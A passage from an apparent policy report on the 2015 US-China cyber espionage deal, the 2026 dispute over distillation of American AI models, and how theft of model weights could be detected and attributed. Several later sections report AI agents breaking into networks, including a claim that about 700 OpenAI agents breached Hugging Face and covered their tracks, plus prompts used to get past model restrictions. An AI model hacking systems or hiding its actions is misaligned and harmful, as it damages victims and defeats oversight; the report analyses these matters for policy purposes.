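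Segal, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, reported in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the hotline between the two ministries was working by August 2016. He thought the two countries shared interests, such as keeping hacking capabilities away from non-state actors, but that it was very difficult to turn these interests into concrete cooperation. The dialogue's main successes were in catching criminals, which didn't require either government to give up any spying.

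Other governments quickly copied the ban. China made a similar deal with the United Kingdom in October 2015, and in November G20 leaders adopted almost the same wording at their summit in Antalya, Turkey. China made a similar commitment to Australia in April 2017, according to *Careful what you wish for* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS.

The G20 version says that no country "should" conduct or support such theft, which is a weaker promise than the American and Chinese governments' statement that they "will" not. It also drops the word "knowingly", which widens the promise, since a government could fall short by supporting thieves without knowing what they did. Burke thinks that the G20 would probably not have acted without the US–China deal, because by some estimates China was the source of over half of all state-sponsored economic espionage.

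### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on China's behaviour comes from a study FireEye published in June 2016. FireEye's analysts reviewed intrusions they had seen since early 2013 while investigating breaches and monitoring customers' networks. They counted each successful entry into a victim's network from outside as a compromise, and linked it to one of 72 groups they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. They identified the groups from clues such as the language settings in the hackers' software, their working hours, and the data they went after. They found 262 compromises, 182 of American organisations and 80 of organisations in 25 other countries. One victim was a private Chinese conglomerate.

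FireEye published the monthly totals as a graph. Some exact figures come from Segal and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), and Chua estimated other figures from the graph by eye.

| Month | Intrusions active that month | Context |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | One month before the indictment |
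| December 2014 | About 35 | |
| August 2015 | About 15 | Officials prepare sanctions |
| September 2015 | About 10 | The presidents make their promise |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | |

Between April 2014 and May 2016 the total fell by about 67. About half of that drop came by the end of 2014, before Obama signed the sanctions order, nearly two-fifths in the first nine months of 2015, and only about a tenth after the summit. FireEye noticed a further dip in the weeks before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment, but the total was already falling by then.

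The graph must show every intrusion active in a given month, not just new ones, because FireEye found only 262 intrusions in more than three years yet counted 60 or more in single months. An intruder who stayed for a year therefore adds to twelve of the totals. The line can fall because hackers break into fewer networks or because victims throw out old intruders, which may have become easier once Mandiant and others had published details of the hackers' tools. The totals for the final months are probably too low, because FireEye could count only the intrusions found by June 2016, but this can't explain a decline that started two years earlier.

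FireEye also had a limited view, mostly of its own customers, and it acknowledged that its coverage varied by region. However, it had no commercial reason to report a decline. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. The directors of the NSA and the CIA, who had their own sources, also said in 2016 that they were seeing fewer Chinese attacks.

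Chua gives the agreement more credit than FireEye does. He calculated that active intrusions fell by 57 percent in the nine months up to August 2015 and by 70 percent in the nine months from September. He also found that the monthly totals varied much less after the summit, and concluded that the agreement had sped up and steadied the decline. Neither calculation is strong evidence. His last reading from the graph is 3, and if the true figure were 4, the later fall would be 60 percent, about the same as the earlier one. The later totals were also close to zero, so they had little room to vary, whatever caused the decline.

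The intrusions that continued were hard to classify. From September 2015 to June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In spring 2016, three groups broke into four semiconductor companies, but FireEye saw no data leave. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. Hackers at a European consulting company gathered files about technology used in American military projects. FireEye said it couldn't tell whether the purpose in such cases was economic or military without seeing where the data ended up. Its director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune (2016) that it was also difficult to know whether the state had sent the intruders.

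The evidence from 2016 is therefore consistent with China keeping its promise, but can't prove that it did. An American official told Reuters that the government was still assessing whether China was complying fully.

### Why did the hacking fall?

The decline began in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot have started it. The indictment of the five officers in May 2014 fits the date best. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder and by 2016 the head of FireEye, credited the charges, the embarrassment Mandiant had caused in 2013, and the threat of sanctions. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, argued that the combination of prosecution, sanctions and diplomacy was working.

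One difficulty with this explanation is that the United States had done little to punish China, as Goldsmith (2016) points out in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted the agreement from the start, suggests that the accusations worked by giving Xi information. Some army units were apparently stealing for companies on their own account, and the leadership may not have known the full extent until American prosecutors published it. If so, Washington helped Xi do something he already wanted to do, which Goldsmith describes as cooperation more than coercion.

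There is some evidence that Xi wanted the agreement. He was trying to bring the army's hackers under central control and to stop officers from making money on the side. The army had once been involved in about 20,000 businesses, and in January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior officers over offences that included selling ranks. At the end of that year Xi moved the hackers into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. According to a 2017 article in The Cipher Brief, written from FireEye's perspective, Chinese groups were known for taking outside work and sometimes hacked Chinese companies too. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, thought that ending commercial theft hurt individual army units and companies a great deal but China as a whole very little.

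The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Xi's anti-corruption campaign began in 2012 and 2013, but hacking was still near its peak in April 2014, and the army's reorganisation came after most of the decline. Reform may explain why the leadership was willing to stop the thefts, while the indictment and the threat of sanctions help explain why it acted when it did. The threat of sanctions is probably the best explanation for the events of summer 2015, since Meng hurried to Washington soon after the threat became public.

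Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. Greg Austin, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy, thinks that China stopped collecting everything it could reach and chose its targets more carefully. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, suspected that hackers were told to keep stealing anything valuable but to be less obvious about it. FireEye's data only partly support this explanation. Its analysts found no coordinated change of method across the groups. One group used the same tools and infrastructure against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, which a general order to be stealthier should have prevented. But the remaining attackers did choose targets more selectively, and a highly skilled group would not have appeared in the data.

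Some groups also shifted to targets in other countries. One that had hacked American organisations until 2014 was breaking into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan by 2016, while still routing its attacks through hacked American servers. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. This wouldn't breach China's promise to Washington if the purpose was military, although the G20's rule covered Russia too.

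These explanations are compatible, and together they make the agreement look more like a consequence of the decline than its cause. The 2017 article in The Cipher Brief describes China as having agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted. The agreement may still have made a return to open theft more embarrassing, but nobody can measure how much hacking would have resumed without it.

### After 2016

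The agreement initially remained in place after Trump succeeded Obama. In October 2017, at a new dialogue on law enforcement and cyber security, the Trump administration and China said they would continue to carry out the 2015 agreement. Burke suggests that, despite China's public position, Xi may have regarded the promise as a personal one to Obama that expired when Trump took office.

Five months later, the US government said China had broken its promise. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative had investigated Chinese practices under Section 301 of American trade law, which allows tariffs in response to unfair treatment. Asia Times quoted its finding that "China continues its policy and practice, spanning more than a decade" of using hacking to take American companies' secrets. In a memorandum published in the Federal Register (2018), the president repeated the charge and ordered action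 on tariffs.

The memorandum complains that the thefts serve China's military modernisation as well as its economy, although the 2015 agreement did not restrict military spying. The finding was also part of the case for a trade war, so the trade officials had reason to describe the problem broadly. That July, Lewis said of the agreement that "most people think it's holding", but warned that the trade war could destroy it (Mitchell, *CSIS' Lewis*, 2018). The State Department was less definite than the trade officials, and said only that it was monitoring China's adherence (Mitchell, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, 2018).

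The United States hardened its position in November, when it publicly accused China of violating the agreement, according to Reuters' *US accuses China of violating an anti-cyber espionage bilateral agreement* (2018). The Trade Representative stated in an update that Chinese hacking had become more sophisticated and frequent since March, as reported in Softpedia's *Chinese failed to fix unfair practices behind trade conflict*.

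Prosecutors also brought new cases, but not all of them count against the agreement. In October they charged Chinese intelligence officers with directing thefts of jet-engine technology, but the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before the summit. In December they charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to break into technology companies and the firms that manage other companies' computers. Those intrusions allegedly continued into 2018, so they are better evidence that the promise had failed.

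Officials and scholars have become more pessimistic since then. In 2024 the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative judged that China had become more aggressive, "particularly through cyber intrusions and cybertheft". In his April 2026 testimony, Lohn recalled the optimism around the summit and said he now heard less optimism about ideological restraint by China. China has continued to deny commercial hacking, so the American government is both the accuser and the main source of evidence for the years after 2016.

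Burke thinks China may never have meant to keep the promise for long, but she thinks its vagueness mattered too. Much new technology has both civilian and military uses, so Chinese leaders could regard stealing it as national security work that the agreement allowed. The Trump administration made this easier by describing economic security as part of national security. If the United States could restrict trade in chips on security grounds, China could claim the same grounds for stealing chip designs.

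### Would the same pressures protect AI models?

In 2015 the threat of sanctions appears to have worked without the United States imposing them. The threat had a deadline, because Xi was about to make a state visit that he wanted to go well, and it targeted a specific practice that Beijing could stop. The 2018 tariffs had no such deadline, and the Section 301 case behind them covered much besides hacking, including the ways China presses foreign companies to hand over technology. China therefore could not have had the tariffs lifted just by ending its intrusions. The US Trade Representative's 2024 review found that the tariffs had encouraged China to drop some of those other practices, but that cyber theft had grown worse.

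The 2015 threat may also have succeeded because China's government had little to lose by stopping the theft. If Lewis is right, much of the benefit went to the officers who stole and the companies that paid them, so even a modest penalty could outweigh the government's gain. A frontier model would be worth far more to the government, for hacking and perhaps for the army, so a threat of the same size would probably achieve less.

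Xi could accept the promise because its narrow wording exempted military spying, but that wording also let each side later describe the same theft differently. A ban that depends on the thief's purpose is hard to apply to technology with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. A ban on taking a named kind of file would avoid that dispute, but it would also require governments to give up some of the spying they exempted in 2015.

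Measuring compliance would also be harder. FireEye could detect a trend because Chinese groups had broken into hundreds of networks and many of the victims were its customers. Only a few laboratories hold frontier weights, and one successful theft could do most of the damage, so a security company that saw no intrusions at those laboratories for a year would have very little evidence of compliance.

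It is uncertain how long China's restraint lasted. FireEye's data are evidence of it for only the first eight months after the summit. The American government formally disputed it after thirty months, though in July 2018 Lewis still thought most people believed it was holding. Thirty months of restraint would be very useful for protecting a model's weights, because at the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a rival could by then match the model with about a thirteenth of the original computing power. The promise would need to last much longer to protect later models, and the rival would have more reason to break it if one of those models were far ahead of its own.

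## Do other rules on cyber espionage cover the theft of weights?

No treaty or settled custom clearly forbids a state from copying another country's model weights in peacetime. The existing rules limit the methods spies may use, ask governments to act against hackers on their own territory, or ban theft for a particular purpose, as the 2015 agreement did. Weight theft is hard to fit under any of these rules because a thief can copy the file without damaging anything, and the same file can be both a company's product and a military tool.

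### What international law says about spying

International law has no general ban on espionage, and nearly every state punishes foreign spies under its own laws while sending spies abroad. The best-known attempt to apply existing law to hacking is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by nineteen legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. The manual is not legally binding. The experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method used may be unlawful.

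Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is one limit on methods. Most of the experts thought that an intelligence officer who enters another country and copies data from a computer there violates its sovereignty. For hacking from abroad, they could agree only on clear cases, such as an intrusion that causes physical damage or disables equipment. A careful theft of weights does neither, because the laboratory's servers keep working as before.

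The other main limit is the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, which requires coercion. A state that secretly copies model weights forces nobody to do anything. It might break this rule later if it threatened to publish them unless the victim's government changed a policy.

The experts also considered the remote theft of a country's nuclear launch codes. A majority thought even this would break no rule, because legality depends on the method, not on how serious the loss is. A few thought a serious enough theft could be unlawful. Weights are unlikely to get stronger protection than launch codes.

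Governments and scholars have criticised the manual from both directions. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, denied that sovereignty imposes any separate rule on cyber operations that fall short of intervention. On that view, remote theft would be lawful in almost every case. Russell Buchan, a British legal scholar, argues in *Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2018) that breaking into computers on another state's territory does violate its sovereignty. He also argues that custom has created no exception for spying, because states spy in secret and deny it, and secret conduct cannot establish a legal custom. France in 2019 and the African Union in 2024 took positions closer to Buchan's.

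The disagreement affects what a victim may do in return. If the theft is lawful, the victim may respond only with measures that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats or restricting trade. If it is unlawful, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise break the law. Suppose an American agency found a stolen copy of a model on a Chinese army server and wanted to wipe it. Under the manual's approach, destroying the data could violate China's sovereignty, so the agency would need to show that the original theft was illegal.

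International courts have given little guidance. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep sealed the documents its security service had seized from a lawyer acting for East Timor. The court was protecting East Timor's communications with its lawyers during an arbitration between the two countries, and an AI company's files have no comparable protection. Australia later returned the documents, and East Timor dropped the case before the court could rule on the seizure.

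Trade law might also cover the theft of weights. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must protect companies' undisclosed information against dishonest commercial practices, and a developer's unpublished weights would probably qualify. But it is disputed whether this duty covers a government's own spying abroad, and the treaty that creates the duty has an exception for essential security interests. When the United States brought a WTO case over China's treatment of intellectual property in 2018, its complaint covered technology licensing but not hacking.

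### The UN norms

In 2015 a group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. A second group explained them in more detail in 2021, and the UN General Assembly has endorsed the norms. None mentions the theft of trade secrets, because the United States did not propose its rule on commercial espionage to the 2015 group, and none mentions AI. Several are still relevant to ways of stealing weights.

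Under the norm on territory, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts, which are breaches of international law by a state. The 2021 group added that a state which learns of such an act should take reasonable steps to deal with it, but need not monitor all activity on its networks. This would be useful if China told the United States that hackers were attacking a Chinese laboratory through American servers. But a criminal gang's theft does not obviously qualify as an internationally wrongful act, and theft by a third government may not either, because spying is not clearly unlawful. A separate norm on helping other countries to prosecute criminals and terrorists fits a gang's theft better.

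Under the supply-chain norm, states should protect the integrity of technology products and prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions. An intelligence service would go against this norm if it planted a backdoor in a network switch bound for a laboratory. The norm would not cover a break-in through a flaw that the manufacturer had left by mistake. The norm on software flaws encourages states to report them responsibly and share remedies, but as American and Chinese practice shows, governments still keep some flaws for their own use.

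A government might also classify its AI laboratories as critical infrastructure, since each state decides for itself what is critical. But the relevant norm protects such infrastructure only from damage or disruption, so corrupting a training run would violate it, while copying the finished weights would not.

In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace their temporary talks with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It was due to hold its first organisational session by March 2026, with a plenary session every year and a review every five years. It works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a norm on weights. China and Russia have long been open to new binding rules, while the United States and its allies prefer to apply existing law and the voluntary norms.

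The UN has gone further on ordinary crime. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, requires its parties to make unauthorised access to computers a crime and to help one another investigate. China signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention could help against a gang that stole weights, but it would not stop intelligence services from stealing them.

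### Where each side draws the line

President Obama set limits on American spying in Presidential Policy Directive 28, issued in January 2014 after the Snowden leaks. It let agencies collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, and forbade collecting them to give American companies a competitive advantage. An order that President Biden signed in 2022 replaced most of the directive but kept this rule. Because the rule depends on the purpose of the collection, it would let the NSA steal a Chinese model to study its military uses.

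Under a footnote to the directive, finding breaches of trade rules or sanctions, or signs of government influence over a company, does not count as seeking a competitive advantage. An agency could therefore collect an AI company's internal records to check whether it had used smuggled chips, and would probably see much of the company's research as well.

Chinese officials have objected to this distinction since the United States began to press it. After the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014, Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber security and accused the United States of large-scale hacking against foreign leaders, companies and individuals. In Beijing's view, the United States had no standing to decide which hacking was acceptable, because it had broken into Huawei.

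The two governments also define security differently. China's National Security Law of 2015 covers the economy and the development of core technologies as well as defence. A Chinese official can reasonably regard catching up in AI as a national security goal in itself, so a theft that helps a Chinese laboratory would serve both commercial and security purposes. American policy has moved in the same direction, for example with its chip controls.

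China's public alternative is the Global Initiative on Data Security, which the foreign minister Wang Yi presented in 2020. It asks states to oppose the theft of important data from other countries' critical infrastructure. Because it applies whatever the thief's purpose, it could on paper protect a laboratory's weights better than the American rule does. But the Chinese government denies hacking foreign companies at all, so the principle has never required it to give up any operation it admits to, whereas the US government admits to spying and renounces one use of the results.

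### Three test cases

A few hypothetical thefts show how little the commercial line would protect weights.

| Theft | Under the 2015 wording | The thief's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| An army steals a model and keeps it | Allowed | The purpose was military |
| The army then gives the model to a national company | Banned if this was the aim of the theft | The decision came later, or the company works for the army |
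| An army steals a model that the victim's forces use | Allowed | The model was a military target |

In the first case, a Chinese army unit copies an American model and uses it to find flaws in foreign software, and no company benefits. Both the 2015 promise and Obama's directive would permit the United States to do the same to a Chinese model. Yet the theft adds to the danger from third parties and the victim loses its lead, whatever the thief's motive.

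The army could dispute that the second case is a breach, although it looks like a clear one, because the 2015 text covers the intention behind the theft, not what happens to the secret afterwards. If the army hands the model to a chatbot company a year later, it can say that it had no such plan when it broke in. The judge in Linwei Ding's case accepted a similar point about timing when he threw out the espionage counts.

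The thief can also say that the company needs the model for military work. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites evidence of dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan working with a Chinese firm on one such system. A supplier could use the stolen weights for an army contract and then train a separate commercial model on their outputs, so its commercial customers would never receive the stolen file.

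An American agency could cause the same problem. Suppose the NSA stole an unreleased Chinese model and asked an American developer to look for weaknesses in it. The purpose would be national security, but the developer's engineers could not forget what they had learned about how the model was made.

The third case is already realistic. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the American armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster. The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling or changing, without the government's approval, an AI system that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A foreign service could argue that such a model is as legitimate a target as a fighter jet's flight software. But the same model, or a closely related one, may also serve millions of ordinary customers, and whoever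 steals it also gets all of its commercial abilities.

As armies adopt more commercial models, fewer weights will count as purely commercial secrets. The distinction would still help if a ministry stole a model at a company's request, provided that investigators found the request. It would also help if the stolen model had an obviously civilian purpose, such as designing furniture, but few frontier models are so specialised.

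### The distillation dispute

The American and Chinese governments disagree sharply about what counts as theft, as their 2026 dispute over distillation shows. The United States complains that Chinese developers use disguised accounts to obtain answers from American models and train their own models on them, against the providers' terms.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he alleged that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as well as prompts that get past a model's restrictions. Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to explore ways of holding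 the distillers accountable.

A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. The bill would also authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the same week, on 24 April, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats worldwide to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek had previously said that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft*.

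The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer reported the phrase) and said Beijing took the protection of intellectual property very seriously. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao described distillation as a common technique of ambiguous legal status that American companies had also used among themselves. She thought Washington had turned a question about engineering and intellectual property into one about national security, and that leading American companies could use that framing to keep rivals out.

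American commerce officials discussed the subject privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property, while the Chinese defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* said the Chinese were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments. So the Chinese accepted that intellectual property can be stolen in this field, but disagreed with the Americans about whether most distillation was an example. On 23 July Bessent publicly threatened sanctions for covert distillation that crossed "the line into IP theft".

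In early September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies listed the American models that each company had allegedly targeted and called distillation the core of the companies' development. They said operators disguised their requests by sending them through resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies described Beijing's role cautiously, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

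That wording matters because, in the 2015 agreement, each government promised not to conduct or "knowingly support" theft. A government that knows about a company's conduct and does nothing has not clearly supported it. Even if distillation counted as theft, the advisory would therefore not show that China had broken its promise.

Beijing rejected the advisory as a whole. The embassy called it a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry, CNN reported, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress came from its own scientific strength. She also said the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on AI.

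### Is distillation theft?

American law does not clearly treat distillation as theft either. Just Security favours sanctions on the Chinese developers, but says it is untested whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Customers receive those outputs on request, so it is hard to call them secret. Just Security finds the American law against unauthorised computer access a better fit, because the distillers allegedly used fraudulent accounts. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

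American companies also disagree about distillation. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face that defended it as an essential technique and warned against sweeping restrictions. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google uses distillation to make its fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The companies' positions follow their commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pushed hardest for the government's investigation, while Nvidia sells chips to companies of every kind.

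CNAS tries to separate legitimate from hostile distillation by asking whether the distiller had permission and whether the resulting model is for a "foreign adversary". The first test is reasonable, though it judges a state's misconduct by a private company's terms of service. Under the second, a European start-up could use fake accounts in the same way and fall outside the definition. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a rule that depends on the offender's nationality.

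American developers also face an obvious charge of hypocrisy, which Just Security acknowledges. They trained their own models on enormous amounts of text scraped from the internet, often by questionable means. This does not excuse fake accounts, but it makes it harder to persuade other countries that learning from someone else's output is theft.

How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is uncertain too. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, data and model design. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic detected came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says each of the three companies' shares would exceed by orders of magnitude a key training set for DeepSeek's R1 model, which Epoch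 AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. Equal shares would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that set, and the shares were not equal, since MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can measure how much a model gained.

Stealing weights is a much clearer offence than distillation, because the thief takes a file that the owner never offered to anyone. China's criminal law punishes people who hack into computers to obtain data, so Beijing could condemn weight theft without changing its view of distillation. But Washington may not want to separate the two. If American officials believe that distillation is how China is catching up, they will think a promise that covers only weights leaves out the main problem. Chinese officials may suspect that any promise about weights will later become a ban on distillation.

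### After the advisory

By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese company on its Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). American suppliers need a licence to sell to organisations on that list. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had been on it since January 2025, but for helping China's military modernisation.

American developers relied more on technical defences. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had been one way to extract a model's reasoning. The agencies had also suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

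A bill introduced on 22 October would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to work with industry to define "distillation attack", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers had also asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins.

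The strongest American measure of the autumn was a rule on chips that took effect on 19 November. It restricts overseas data centres from providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the rule could delay the next flagship models from Zhipu and Moonshot by months. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its latest model. The rule applies to companies because of where they have their headquarters, whether or not they have distilled anything, so a Chinese developer cannot escape it by stopping distillation. The 2018 tariffs had the same weakness as a way to change behaviour.

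On the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

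## Can a state check a pledge on weights without exposing its own laboratories?

Two kinds of pledge could protect model weights, and they need different checks. Under a no-theft pledge, a state promises not to steal its rival's weights or knowingly help anyone else steal them. Each side can look for breaches in its own laboratories, though it will probably miss some. Under a security pledge, a state promises to guard its own weights well. Its rival can check that only by inspecting the laboratories, and learning how the defences work would also show the inspectors how to get past them.

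### What a theft leaves behind

A thief copies the weights and leaves the original file in place, so a company has to find traces of the break-in, such as a strange login or unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Several terabytes copied quickly should stand out in the records. But a thief can also send the file in small pieces over several weeks, and an employee with the right access might carry it out on a drive.

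Spies tend to stay in a network for a long time before anyone finds them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, puts the median time between a break-in and its discovery at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans working in foreign companies' IT departments. Intruders who stay for a long time often hide in devices at the edge of a network, where standard monitoring is usually absent. Endigest, which publishes machine-written summaries of technical articles, gives an average of 122 days for espionage and North Korean cases. If that is right, a typical spy would have time to copy a two-terabyte model six times, even at the ten-megabit-per-second limit in RAND's example. These figures leave out intruders who were never found.

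Once a company finds an intruder, its government has to work out who sent him. Porter, then FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, considered this easier than sceptics of the 2015 agreement had feared (*Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, 2017). He explained that hacking groups attack many victims and reuse some of their tools, servers and people, so investigators can link one break-in to others. If the same group spies on legislatures in South-East Asia, Chinese dissidents in California and sensitive US government files, few sponsors other than Beijing make sense.

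This method works less well for weights. An intelligence service that built new tools for one operation against one laboratory would leave investigators little to compare. Porter also noted that analysts sometimes can't tell which data an intruder took, so the victim might not know whether the intruder had copied the weights or only read some test results.

Proving a theft to other governments can also expose how the victim detected it. The best evidence might be an intercepted message, or a copy of the file on one of the rival's servers, and publishing either would show the rival which system to repair. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this a "disclosure dilemma", because a state that reveals evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect more of it. A government might therefore keep quiet about a theft it knows of, and the thief would conclude that it had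 got away with it. The chance of detection in the payoff model should count only thefts that the victim is willing to act on.

### When AI does the breaking in

Porter's method relies on human habits, but AI agents now do much of the work that used to reveal those habits. Kang Lee describes a four-day attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Up to eight agents, which the attackers had assembled from free software, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream, which analysed the attack, couldn't tell which model the agents ran on. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name its source.

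Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced 25 operations in an August and September 2026 campaign to what it believes was one person or a small team, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). The operations targeted at least 19 organisations, seven of them in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. The attackers used Cairn, a free program that gives an AI model a goal and lets it choose each step. They often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line instruction.

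Unit 42 found the attackers' server in Hong Kong and the Chinese text they had added to the model's instructions, and it identified which of three Chinese models had run each operation. Even so, it had only "moderate confidence" that the campaign was intelligence collection linked to China. Anyone can rent a server in Hong Kong, write instructions in Chinese or download the same models. The choice of targets is harder to fake, but a private hacker hoping to sell secrets might choose many of the same ones. However, an automated attack can leave a detailed record, which helps investigators if they find it.

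In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, the head of a security company says a convincing false flag, in which attackers imitate another group, used to take considerable expertise and resources. AI can now help them copy another group's style, language and choice of servers. Others in the article say AI also helps defenders recognise patterns in traffic. Everyone quoted works for a company that sells security products or services, and none of them gives figures for either effect.

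The company that runs a model sometimes has the best evidence of its misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic could observe the activity because the hackers had accounts on its service. When hackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, no company has records of what they do with it. Kang Lee says the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of their products.

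An intruder may not be working for any government. The opinion article *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) reports that nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and then covered their tracks. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer took part. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing would have had good reason to blame American intelligence, and the American government might not have known what had happened.

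### Does the rival's model reveal the theft?

If a thief puts a stolen model into a product, the owner can compare it with the original. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they give similar answers. A copy keeps traces of the original, although *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that a thief can easily alter it. The thief can train the copy a little further, delete some weights, or store them less precisely. The thief can also shuffle the model's internal units, which changes the file but not the answers.

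*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that still recognised copies after changes of this kind. It also distinguished copies from distilled models, which is essential in a dispute between the United States and China. The test needs the suspect model's weights, so an American company could run it on any model whose weights a Chinese developer has published, but not on one offered only as a service. According to the paper, even a match doesn't prove wrongdoing without other evidence, such as release records.

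Other tests need only a model's outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) runs each model on 250 pieces of text and measures how similar the outputs are. The method also finds similarities between models that share no weights, so it can suggest which pairs to investigate but can't prove copying. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) covers a harder case, in which the owner has its own model's weights but can only send questions to the suspect model. Distillation makes these tests hard to interpret because it trains one model to answer like another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most tests of a model's origin lack rigorous statistical guarantees.

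A high rate of false alarms can make an accurate-looking test useless. Suppose one suspect model in 50 is a stolen copy. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Test compares | Stolen copies it flags | Other models it wrongly flags | Chance that a flagged model is stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 95% | 1% | 66% |
| Answers | 95% | 20%, mostly distilled models | 9% |

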